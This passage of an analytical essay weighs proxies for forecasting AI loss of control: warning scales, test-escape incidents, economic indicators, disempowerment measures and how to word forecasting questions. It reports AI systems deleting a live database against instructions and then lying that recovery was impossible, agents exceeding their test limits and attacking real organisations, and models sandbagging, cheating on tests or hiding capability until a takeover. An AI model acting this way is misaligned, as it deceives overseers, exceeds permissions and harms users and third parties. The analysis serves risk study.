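| 5 | Controls fail, corrections don't work and harm occurs at scale |

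Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and it is hard to work out from their evidence. In one of their cases, from 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. They count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. Those three indicators, together with concealment and harm, cover most of the description of Level 4. But they also call the event isolated and quickly contained, which sounds like Level 2. The rules join many of their conditions with semicolons and "and/or", so two careful analysts could put the same event two levels apart.

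The scheme can easily give false alarms. One of its indications of goal misgeneralisation is that AI coding assistants often write insecure code, but human programmers do too. The warning levels also depend on how widespread incidents are, without adjusting for how much people use AI. If companies run ten times as many agents next year and each is as safe as before, there will be about ten times as many incidents, and the warning level could rise.

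It can also give false comfort. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control may happen in a way nobody foresaw, that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that AI may act faster than people can respond. Their advisers thought loss of control might emerge gradually, and the levels work best in that case. If AI systems instead avoid causing trouble until they expect to win, like the rebels in Karnofsky's comparison, the level could stay low until just before a takeover.

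Nobody can check a list of AI indicators against a past takeover, whereas Cold War analysts knew from earlier wars what preparations for war looked like. The scheme may still help people agree beforehand on what to do, so that an official who sees several indicators in one system doesn't have to start by arguing about whether this is serious. For a forecasting question, though, the rules would need to name who sets the level and state which conditions are sufficient.

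### Waiting for a fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people shouldn't count on anything as clear as the *warning shot* many expect. A warning shot is an incident bad enough to change minds but small enough to recover from. He started from a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

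In groups of three real participants, somebody reported the smoke 38% of the time. If each participant had a 75% chance of reporting it, independent of the others, the figure would have been 98%. Each person looked to the others to see whether to worry, and saw people who seemed calm. According to Yudkowsky, a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected that no event would do this for AGI before it was too late, so he thought people who wait for general agreement before preparing are in effect deciding never to prepare.

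Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that a fire alarm is the wrong model for public discussion of AI risk. People have acted on other large risks without anything like one. Evidence and open discussion can build up until speaking out becomes easier, and many smaller events can each have part of an alarm's effect.

The incidents of 2026 are a reasonable test of both views. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. AISI had its own incident in an exercise comparing two simulated networks, with seven models and 122 runs. It found that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later investigated why Anthropic's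 Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on.

These break-ins are weak evidence that AI could take over. Martin writes that most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. AI systems that are far from able to disempower anyone could do that. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is close to takeover ability, and that incidents like these are 90% likely if it is and 80% likely if it isn't. Seeing them would raise the forecast only to about 11%. An agent that kept control of outside computers while people tried to remove it would be much stronger evidence.

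The incidents are better evidence about motive and opportunity, because agents went beyond what their testers had allowed and the barriers around them failed. This happened at several companies and at a government institute whose job is to test AI safely, so one careless team can't explain it.

AISI responded by tightening the security of its tests. In October, US agencies led by the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency urged AI developers to strengthen test environments and stop models from escaping. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls this guidance the federal government's most detailed on the subject, though it is voluntary. After the Zero Energy result in December, NCSC called on organisations to act in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

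This is closer to what Grace described. People acted on a narrower problem without first having to agree that a takeover was near. But a weaker version of Yudkowsky's argument still holds, because the official responses were about test environments and network security. Someone who saw the incidents as an early stage of losing control and someone who saw them as sloppy engineering could both support the same guidance without agreeing any more about takeover than before.

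The response also makes later incidents harder to interpret. If developers follow the guidance, fewer models will escape from tests, even if the models become more capable and behave no better. A forecaster who uses the number of escapes as a proxy could mistake stronger barriers for safer AI.

### How these proxies mislead

A false alarm can lead people to waste money or ignore the next warning. False comfort is worse, because people may keep deploying a system they should have stopped. The table gives the more likely error for each fault and what would reveal it.

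| Fault | What would reveal it | More likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The test is too easy for the best models | Scores bunch near 100% | False comfort about further progress |
| Testers give the model too little time or computing power | Scores rise when they allow more | False comfort |
| The model hides its ability | It does better after extra training, or when it can't tell that it's in a test | False comfort |
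| A company drops or loosens a threshold | The old and new wording differ | False comfort |
| The model cheats | Records of the run show a shortcut | False alarm about skill |
| The test leaves out defenders | Success falls when testers add them | False alarm |

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public hacking test, so ExploitBench can't show whether any later model is better. FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular that uses real software and hardware, can still measure improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of "Easy" challenges, 30% of "Medium" and 39% of "Hard", compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. The labels are only a rough guide to difficulty, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. After Zero Energy, a score of zero on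 the Elite challenges shouldn't reassure anyone that the next model will also score zero.

Limits on computing can matter just as much. AISI has found that raising these limits changes both how capable agents appear and how fast they seem to be improving. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its estimate the previous November. At the newer rate, the length would grow about sixfold in a year, rather than nearly threefold. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then beat the faster trend too. For the February estimate, AISI allowed each model 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. Under the February limit, testers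 would have stopped a typical successful run about 3% of the way through and recorded a failure.

It is hard to stop a model from noticing that it is in a test. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which gives false comfort, or do something reckless because it thinks the situation isn't real, which gives a false alarm. METR put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour when it assessed motive.

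Cheating also makes test results hard to interpret, and AISI found it in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that finds the answer by exploiting a fault in the test gets too high a score, because it hasn't shown the skill the test was meant to measure. But its willingness to break rules to get a result is a worrying sign about its motives. Testers should report the two findings separately, because one number can't represent both.

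Changes to thresholds are easier to spot if someone keeps the old wording. After OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025, a reader who looked only at the current list of dangers would have had no reason to worry about persuasion. Anthropic's two biology thresholds can mislead in a milder way. Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the higher threshold, but someone who reads only that may not realise that an earlier model had already reached the lower one.

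Careful wording of a forecasting question can address many of these faults. For example, to test the ability that Zero Energy left out, a question writer could ask: "By the end of 2028, will AISI report that an AI system, without human help, gained administrative control of a hardened simulated network in at least half of ten or more runs, while a human security team tried to stop it?" The rules should also set the computing budget, exclude runs in which the model cheated, and require the team to start without knowing how the model will attack. If AISI never runs such a test, the question should resolve as Annulled, because a No would count an untested ability as absent.

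## Using economic and social measures as proxies for lost human influence

People could slowly lose control of their future as AI systems replace them in jobs, offices and public life, even if no AI system breaks into a network or escapes from a test. Hacking scores would reveal little about such a loss, but economic and social statistics might reveal more, and many are easy to put in a forecasting question.

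### Growth

GDP is the most resolvable of these measures, since governments publish it on a fixed schedule and even people who disagree about AI can agree on how to read it. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that it has only a loose connection to the point of no return. Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of better AI. Each would need certain abilities, and each would then take some time to follow:

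- date of the boom = date AI gains the abilities that raise growth + delay before they do;
- date of the point of no return = date AI gains the abilities that cause it + delay before they do.

Suppose AI systems that could automate much of the economy arrive in 2029, but companies need six years to build factories and reorganise work around them. Systems that could dominate politics arrive in 2031 and take only one year to do so. The point of no return comes in 2032 and the economic boom in 2035, even though the economic abilities came first. If companies needed only two years, the boom would come in 2031, a year before the point of no return.

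Kokotajlo accepts that either can come first. He thinks anyone who expects them to arrive together has to show that the two sets of abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

In one of his scenarios, the difference comes from cost. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day might be worth the money as the power behind a political faction, but it's far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. In another, rival superpowers keep most of the world's best AI research to themselves. The technology could make the economy grow much faster, but nobody will sell it. (His comparison with the European conquests makes the same point from history.)

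There is still a good case for watching growth. If systems that could take over the world develop from slightly weaker ones, the weaker ones should be able to do a lot of valuable work first. Companies are trying hard to sell AI, so that work would be hard to miss in the national accounts. Paul Christiano defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, which would be easy to notice.

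But the world could pass Christiano's test without useful warning. Kokotajlo imagines a government and a technology company building a human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The system persuades the government that its safeguards are good enough, and the point of no return passes. Because the system is expensive and still under some restrictions, output then doubles in four years before it doubles in one. Economists would record a slow takeoff, but only after it was too late to act on it.

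So a boom would be good evidence that powerful AI is in wide use, while ordinary growth is only weak reassurance.

Economists can also check several indicators for signs of a boom instead of relying on growth alone. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* covers 12 indicators, including output, interest rates, electricity generation and the share of income that goes to capital instead of labour. In mid-2026 the lab rated two as strong evidence of a takeoff, three as mild and seven as neutral, and saw no decisive evidence overall.

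Even a strong rating can't show that AI is responsible for a trend. The lab uses data up to 2019 to simulate the values each indicator would take if it had levelled off in 2010. A recent value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% counts as strong. A trend that began long before modern AI can therefore earn a strong rating just by continuing. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in private fixed assets, earned their ratings this way. The lab designed the test like this deliberately. An indicator that really had levelled off would also reach at least "mild" 20% of the time by chance, so two or three of the 12 would be expected to do so even if all of them had levelled off.

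The most interesting indicator of lost human influence is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to capital, counted across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines could make more machines with no paid human work, which is close to the self-sufficient AI population that Cotra chose as a substitute for takeover. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that this share is flat or falling slightly. Even at 100%, people might still own and control the machines.

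### A loss with no obvious threshold

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through steady improvements in AI, without any AI system seizing power. Employers listen to workers partly because they need their labor, and governments likewise listen partly because they need their citizens. As AI systems become better and cheaper substitutes, that need fades, and people lose much of their bargaining power. The paper also warns that GDP growth could hide this loss, because an economy might boom while people have less and less say in what it produces.

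Lost influence is hard to write a question about because each step may look sensible. Suppose that each month, institutions hand AI systems 2% of the decisions people still make. The human share halves in just under three years and drops to about 9% in ten, but no month looks any different from the one before. You could ask when the share will fall below 50%, but as with the point of no return, any cut-off would be arbitrary. Kulveit and colleagues leave the critical thresholds as an open research question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same concern about armed forces, where people might not notice small losses of control until they had given up their authority.

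Real events may be much less smooth than gradual scenarios suggest. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down. People in them put up little resistance as catastrophe approaches. In practice, people might organise against AI, and countries might respond differently from one another. The expectation of powerful AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives.

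This is a good reason not to predict the year of disempowerment by extending a trend line, but it doesn't show that resistance would work. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI might remove that need. Whether disempowerment is permanent depends on whether people could still reverse the trend if they decided to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back.

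### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, a US policy research organisation, try to measure both parts. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

The central idea is a *decisive coalition*, a group whose members can settle a choice if they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive when any member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures of how power is shifting:

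- how decisive coalitions are distributed, meaning which groups can settle which choices;
- how large the minimal coalitions are;
- who belongs to them, and in particular how many members are human.

They also describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. Institutions can remove people from decisions, give AI systems a share in them, or let AI systems shape which options people consider.

In a committee of five people that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The committee could keep all five people but gradually add seats for AI systems.

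| AI seats | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | All human | All AI | Average human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 of 7 | 35 | 5 | 0 | 71% |
| 4 | 5 of 9 | 126 | 1 | 0 | 56% |
| 6 | 6 of 11 | 462 | 0 | 1 | 45% |

The five people keep their seats and votes as AI seats are added. With four AI seats, the people can still win a vote if all five agree. With a fifth, they can't, because a majority of ten is six. They also can no longer vote to remove the AI seats on their own, so the fifth seat is a point of no return for this committee. Someone who tracked only the average human share would see it fall from 56% to 50% to 45% as the AI seats went from four to six, and couldn't tell from those figures when the people lost the ability to win a vote by themselves.

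Moon and Boudreaux identify a *terminal state* in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If each seat counts as a separate voter, the committee with six AI seats has 462 minimal coalitions, so it hasn't reached this state. But if the six AI systems are copies of one model that always vote together, they are effectively one voter with six votes. That voter can win every vote alone, so the committee has reached the terminal state.

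The people lost the power to win by themselves one seat before the terminal state, so that state could come too late to serve as a warning. It also isn't always a bad sign, since a jury that must be unanimous also has a single minimal coalition, made up of all the jurors. An official would need to check both how many coalitions are left and who is in them.

Counting seats fails altogether when AI systems control the agenda. Imagine that three people have to choose between a hospital, a school and a railway:

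| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | Hospital | School | Railway |
| Hugo | School | Railway | Hospital |
| Ines | Railway | Hospital | School |

Suppose three people must choose between a hospital, a school and a railway, and an AI system decides which two options they vote on. The hospital would beat the school by two votes to one, the school would beat the railway, and the railway would beat the hospital. The AI system can therefore get any of the three results without casting a vote, even though humans hold every seat and any two of them can outvote the third.

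In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people wouldn't know about options they never saw. An auditor could look for it by sometimes asking people to list their own options before they see the AI system's list. Boudreaux does something similar when he uses AI, because he worries that he'll tend to accept whatever it gives him.

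The model is hard to apply because most real decisions aren't votes. Finding the decisive coalitions in a hospital or a ministry would require working out who can overrule whom in practice, which the organisation chart may not show accurately.

### Could people take the decisions back?

Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to track these coalitions over time and to consider a minimum human presence in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. They also advise measuring whether organisations could restore human decision-making if they had to, which would require people with the right expertise, knowledge of how the institution works, and somewhere for them to deliberate.

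Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might fail to take back control from AI. AI systems that had control would have to agree to give it up. People might no longer have the skills to do the work. And removing AI from every institution that had come to rely on it could be very expensive and complicated.

Skills are probably the easiest of these to test. A tax office could switch off its AI systems for a week every year and have staff handle a random sample of cases, which experts would then check. If staff got 95% right one year, 80% three years later and 55% three years after that, the office would be losing its ability to work without AI, even if its normal service was better than ever. The result would be resolvable and arrive early enough to act on. But it would cover only one office, and a planned week without AI is much easier than removing a system that somebody wants to keep or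 that resists removal.

AI could erode skills even when it gives excellent advice. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes an economic model in which accurate AI gives people less reason to learn things for themselves. Their learning maintains the general knowledge everyone shares, so that knowledge declines too. In the model, which has a tipping point, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI can do more harm than good. An organisation that measured only the quality of its AI system's answers would not detect the decline in knowledge.

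### Conversations that could disempower someone

Most of this work is theoretical, but researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have looked for signs of disempowerment in how people use AI now. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone's real values are, the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes.

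They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives these rates for severe potential:

| Type | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
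| Distorted value judgments | Someone relies on Claude for moral judgments in general | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | Someone hands over many decisions across their life | 1 in 6,000 |

At the first rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases a day. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in some areas, such as relationships and lifestyle, where it appeared in around 8% of conversations.

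The ratings are rough. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a model's rating of "moderate" would still count as close to a person's rating of "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

They also found signs of actual harm. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, someone seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In about 1 in 5,600, someone had done something they seemed to regret, such as sending a message Claude had written. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret something don't always go back and tell Claude.

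The team looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase.

A change in who gives feedback might explain a rise in the share of rated conversations that are disempowering. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If better models cut those complaints to 100, the same 50 conversations make up 7.1% of the total instead of 5%, although nobody is any more disempowered. Sharma and colleagues consider this explanation among others and can't tell which is right.

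Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average. They gave below-average ratings when there were signs that they had acted against their values, but above-average ratings when they had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. This makes it hard to detect lost influence by asking people whether they feel in control, because those who have been most misled may be the most satisfied.

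Even a perfect count of these conversations would be weak evidence of whether humanity is losing control. Someone who sends an ex-partner a message Claude wrote may regret it, but the government still needs their vote and taxes. A well-informed person who acts on their own values could lose their job and all political influence without having a conversation the study would flag. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they measured, and say it could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

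They suggest that if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams defer too much, important work could drift away from human values. The study didn't test this. It also counts a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values, whereas for Moon and Boudreaux a lost skill could stop people from taking back control. A forecaster who learned that the rate of severe conversations had doubled should worry about chatbots and vulnerable users, but shouldn't change their forecast of disempowerment by much.

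### Using AI is not the same as losing control to it

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects to measuring lost influence by how much people use AI, because the figures, though plentiful, don't separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. If AI writes all of someone's code, they may have lost control of their work or may be getting far more done. Boudreaux says that in many ways his own agency has grown with AI, because he can now build apps and simulations he never thought he could.

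The post suggests that researchers could tell the difference by interviewing people about how they use AI, or by asking them whether they feel disempowered, though the Claude ratings show how asking them this can go wrong. Researchers could also test whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can produce the particular image they have in mind has more power over the result than one who keeps generating images and picks the best.

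Researchers could also try mathematical definitions of power, but these have their own problems. One definition, *empowerment*, measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. In the post's example, an AI hands you a remote control for the universe without telling you what the buttons do. If each of eight buttons reliably does something different, your empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, whether or not you know which is which. Another definition, *POWER*, measures how well someone could expect to do across a range of possible goals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) points out that POWER depends on which goals you assume are likely, and that it gives a high score to someone who gets everything they want regardless of what they do, so a well-kept pet could score highly.

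The most practical suggestion is to test whether human overseers are approving AI decisions without checking them. Suppose officials review 1,000 AI decisions a year and now overrule only 20, down from 100. The AI system may have improved, or the officials may have stopped paying attention. To find out, a tester could slip in 50 decisions with known mistakes. If the officials catch 45, they are still checking, but if they catch 10, their approval means very little. The share of planted mistakes caught also makes a better forecasting question than the override rate, which RAND lists as a warning sign, because the override rate could fall for either reason.

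A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* adds that oversight can fail even when the overseer spots the mistake. Officials may fear legal liability if they intervene, or their institution may respond too slowly. A thorough test would therefore check whether anyone reverses the decision.

Public dashboards mostly fall short of this standard. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website about gradual disempowerment, gathers metrics of AI's influence over important social functions. But as Boudreaux's experience suggests, AI's influence can grow without people losing theirs, so showing that people have lost influence takes more evidence than a rise in these metrics.

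The AI Dominance Monitor at least refers to human control in its scale. It scores labour, the military, government and media daily. A score of 50 means AI is significant but humans keep dominant control, 75 means AI operates at scale and frequently bypasses humans, and 90 means near-total AI dominance. Its rules also sensibly exclude predictions and opinion.

The scores still come from the wrong kind of evidence. An AI model produces them from five web searches and some public data from sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code. News reports can show that a ministry has bought an AI system, but seldom whether anyone there still overrules it. A slow loss of control might produce very little news. The scale also combines how widely institutions use AI with how often it bypasses people, so it is unclear how to score a country that uses AI everywhere under close human supervision.

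You could easily write a resolvable question about whether the government score will pass 75 by 2030. But the score would be an AI model's estimate of how much power AI has, so a change of model could move it without any change in the government.

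## Deciding how much resolvability to give up for relevance

A question about human control itself is worth asking, but it may never be resolved. Question writers can replace it with one that is easy to settle, such as a question about a dashboard score, but the answer will reveal little about human control. They have to decide how much relevance to give up to make a question easier to resolve.

Kokotajlo would favor relevance. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he proposes judging how slow an AI takeoff is by how far five conditions hold before the first major potential point of no return: people have smaller failures to learn from, the important AI systems aren't all copies of one model, alarm about the risk is widespread, many projects share the lead, and the world has become visibly strange. He admits that this definition has no precise resolution criteria,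 but he would rather work hard to make the right definition precise than use the wrong one because it is easier.

Checking the five conditions would be very hard in this case, because someone would have to know which years came just before the point of no return, and nobody knows how to date that point.

Karger and colleagues call the problem a rigour-relevance trade-off. Rigorous answers to the questions that matter most for policy may take decades, when it could be too late to act. They propose a mix of questions, some easy to resolve but of doubtful relevance, and others clearly relevant but hard to resolve. For the first kind, they look for early signs that are closely linked to the long-run outcome but not to one another, so that each adds information. For the second, they would use reciprocal scoring.

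### Claims that nothing can settle in time

Critics think this is too generous to people who predict disaster. Sempere writes that some views about AI can't be falsified until AI turns on humanity, and that the people who hold them don't have strong enough views about the near future to bet on it. He points to a series of late 2021 conversations involving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, which "didn't result in a string of $100k bets".

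They did lead to one small bet, which Paul Christiano describes in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. If it happened, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit", meaning that people who had trusted the two equally would have a reason to trust him twice as much, because he had given the event twice the probability. If it didn't, Christiano would get only an eighth of a bit, because the 92% chance he gave to AI failing was about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. AI systems reached gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano agreed that he had lost.

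They had also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". One candidate was whether the world economy would double in any four-year period before the world ended. Christiano thought this more likely than Yudkowsky did and was happy to bet. But under the terms he suggested, Yudkowsky would win only once the end looked too close for another four years of growth. So the lack of bets doesn't prove that Yudkowsky had no near-term views, since some of his views were very hard to turn into bets that would pay him in time.

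Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue more broadly, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that a theory about training should also make predictions about the AI systems we already have. They are answering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that today's training methods would give a superintelligent AI alien preferences and that it would kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues compare distrusting well-behaved AI to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to work wants to poison the office, which is possible but would take specific evidence to believe. The three run an AI company and say that their critics accuse them of destroying the world, so they aren't neutral, but their argument still deserves an answer.

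A theory that fits every observation gets no support from any of them. This also applies to the optimistic view that AI will stay under control, which fits years of good behaviour and which only a disaster would refute. If both sides expect good behaviour until AI is strong enough to take control, good behaviour before then can't favour either side. It is sensible to distrust anyone who is very confident, in either direction, about something so hard to check. That is a problem for a book whose title states that everyone dies, but much less of one for a forecaster who gives a 20% chance.

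Barnett and colleagues make a prediction that people could check. They expect a long middle stage in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. They expect people to use that time to find and fix problems. If an AI system resisted its developer for a month and then lost, that would support their prediction, but it would also frighten most of the people they are arguing with.

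### What each kind of question costs

Someone who gives a 30% chance of "losing control of AI" by 2036 can't build a track record from that forecast, because nobody will be able to score it. The forecaster also gets no feedback and may keep making the same mistake.

People may also be answering different questions, which makes their median hard to interpret. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of human-level AGI, and "losing control" must have more.

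Vague wording also lets people reinterpret their forecasts later. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, yet have always maintained that their theories fit the new evidence. Barnett and colleagues can't tell whether the two reinterpreted their old claims or had made claims vague enough to fit any evidence, a question that written rules and a date would have settled.

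Precise wording creates a different problem, because people may put a lot of effort into forecasting the wrong thing. One of the first questions in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress asked how many papers on natural language processing would appear on a particular website by 2030. The answer will be an exact number, but it's hard to think of a decision that depends on it.

Small details in the criteria can also make a milestone less relevant. A prize challenge for the mathematics olympiad required developers to release their AI system publicly before the contest began. Yudkowsky called this requirement a foolish obstacle because a system could have the mathematical ability and still not qualify. He limited his own prediction to the ability itself.

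Even "leading lab" takes work to define. Sempere defines it as a lab that has, in the last two years, done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. This definition works only as long as somebody keeps good records of the size of training runs.

### When a vague question is worth more

Invented numbers can illustrate the tradeoff between relevance and resolvability. Suppose the chance of takeover is 20%. A crisp question covers only a quarter of takeovers, as Greenblatt thought the 2023 study's definition did, but it resolves Yes only if a takeover happens. A vague question covers all takeovers, but its judges miss 20% of them and wrongly announce one in 20% of the futures without a takeover.

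Out of 1,000 futures, 200 have a takeover. The crisp question resolves Yes in 50 of these and No in the other 950 futures, 150 of which also have a takeover. After a No, the chance of takeover is therefore still 15.8%. The value of information is today's uncertainty, 0.722 bits, minus the average uncertainty left after the answer. A Yes leaves none, so the crisp question provides

0.722 − 0.95 × 0.629 ≈ 0.124 bits.

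The vague question resolves Yes in 320 futures, half of them with a takeover, and No in 680, of which 40 have one. It provides

0.722 − (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 0.323) ≈ 0.182 bits.

| Question | Yes answers per 1,000 | Chance of takeover after Yes | After No | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp, covers a quarter of takeovers | 50 | 100% | 15.8% | 0.124 bits |
| Vague, 20% error each way | 320 | 50% | 5.9% | 0.182 bits |
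| Vague, 25% error each way | 350 | 43% | 7.7% | 0.123 bits |
| Vague, 30% error each way | 380 | 37% | 9.7% | 0.077 bits |

At 20% error, the vague question is more useful even though it gives the wrong answer more often, in 200 futures instead of 150. The crisp question nearly always resolves No, and a No hardly changes anyone's mind. The two are equally useful when the judges are wrong about 25% of the time. On these numbers, Kokotajlo's preference is right if judges can recognise a takeover, or its absence, more than about 75% of the time, but nobody has measured whether they can.

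There's also a good argument for asking both questions. Together they provide about 0.269 bits of information if the judges' mistakes are independent of which takeovers the crisp question covers.

But the calculation assumes that the judges are equally likely to err in either direction, and real judges may not be. Suppose a cautious panel misses 60% of takeovers and wrongly announces one in only 5% of the futures without a takeover. It is wrong in 160 futures, fewer than the judges with 20% error, but its verdicts provide only 0.106 bits, less than the crisp question. Readers also have to know which way a panel leans to interpret its verdict correctly. If the judges mostly rule according to their existing views on AI, readers will learn little from the verdict beyond who was on the panel.

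A worse problem is that there may be nobody left to read the answer. Suppose the quarter of takeovers that the crisp question covers are the ones that kill everyone. Then anyone who reads the answer will find a No, which they could have predicted without asking, so the answer gives them none of the 0.124 bits. The vague question would do better, because people would survive the other takeovers, but by then AI systems might be choosing the judges.

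The calculation also gives an answer in 2100 the same value as one next year, which is wrong for anyone hoping to prevent a takeover.

### Whether a good record earns trust

Resolvable questions could be useful even when their subjects aren't relevant to AI takeover, if they showed whose forecasts about takeover to trust. That depends on whether skill at forecasting resolvable questions carries over to forecasting takeover.

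In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd thinks you would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

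Todd's own record shows the risk of trusting one forecaster on everything. He expected faster progress than most forecasters did and still underestimated how well AI would do at mathematics and programming. Yet he thinks he may have overestimated revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion a year for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. If someone can be too cautious about AI's capabilities and too optimistic about its revenue, a good record on either is weak evidence that they can predict an AI takeover.

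The Forecasting Research Institute has looked directly for a connection. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers the 38 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Four were about AI test results, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
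|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

A factor of two to four is probably a more reasonable estimate of how much more credible the experts look than the factor of about 65 that comes from multiplying the four ratios. Multiplying them would make sense if the results were four separate surprises, but they were probably closer to one, which is that AI improved faster than people expected.

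Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. For example, both were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

The Forecasting Research Institute found essentially no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The same rule would do very well on yearly forecasts of AI takeover until a takeover happened.

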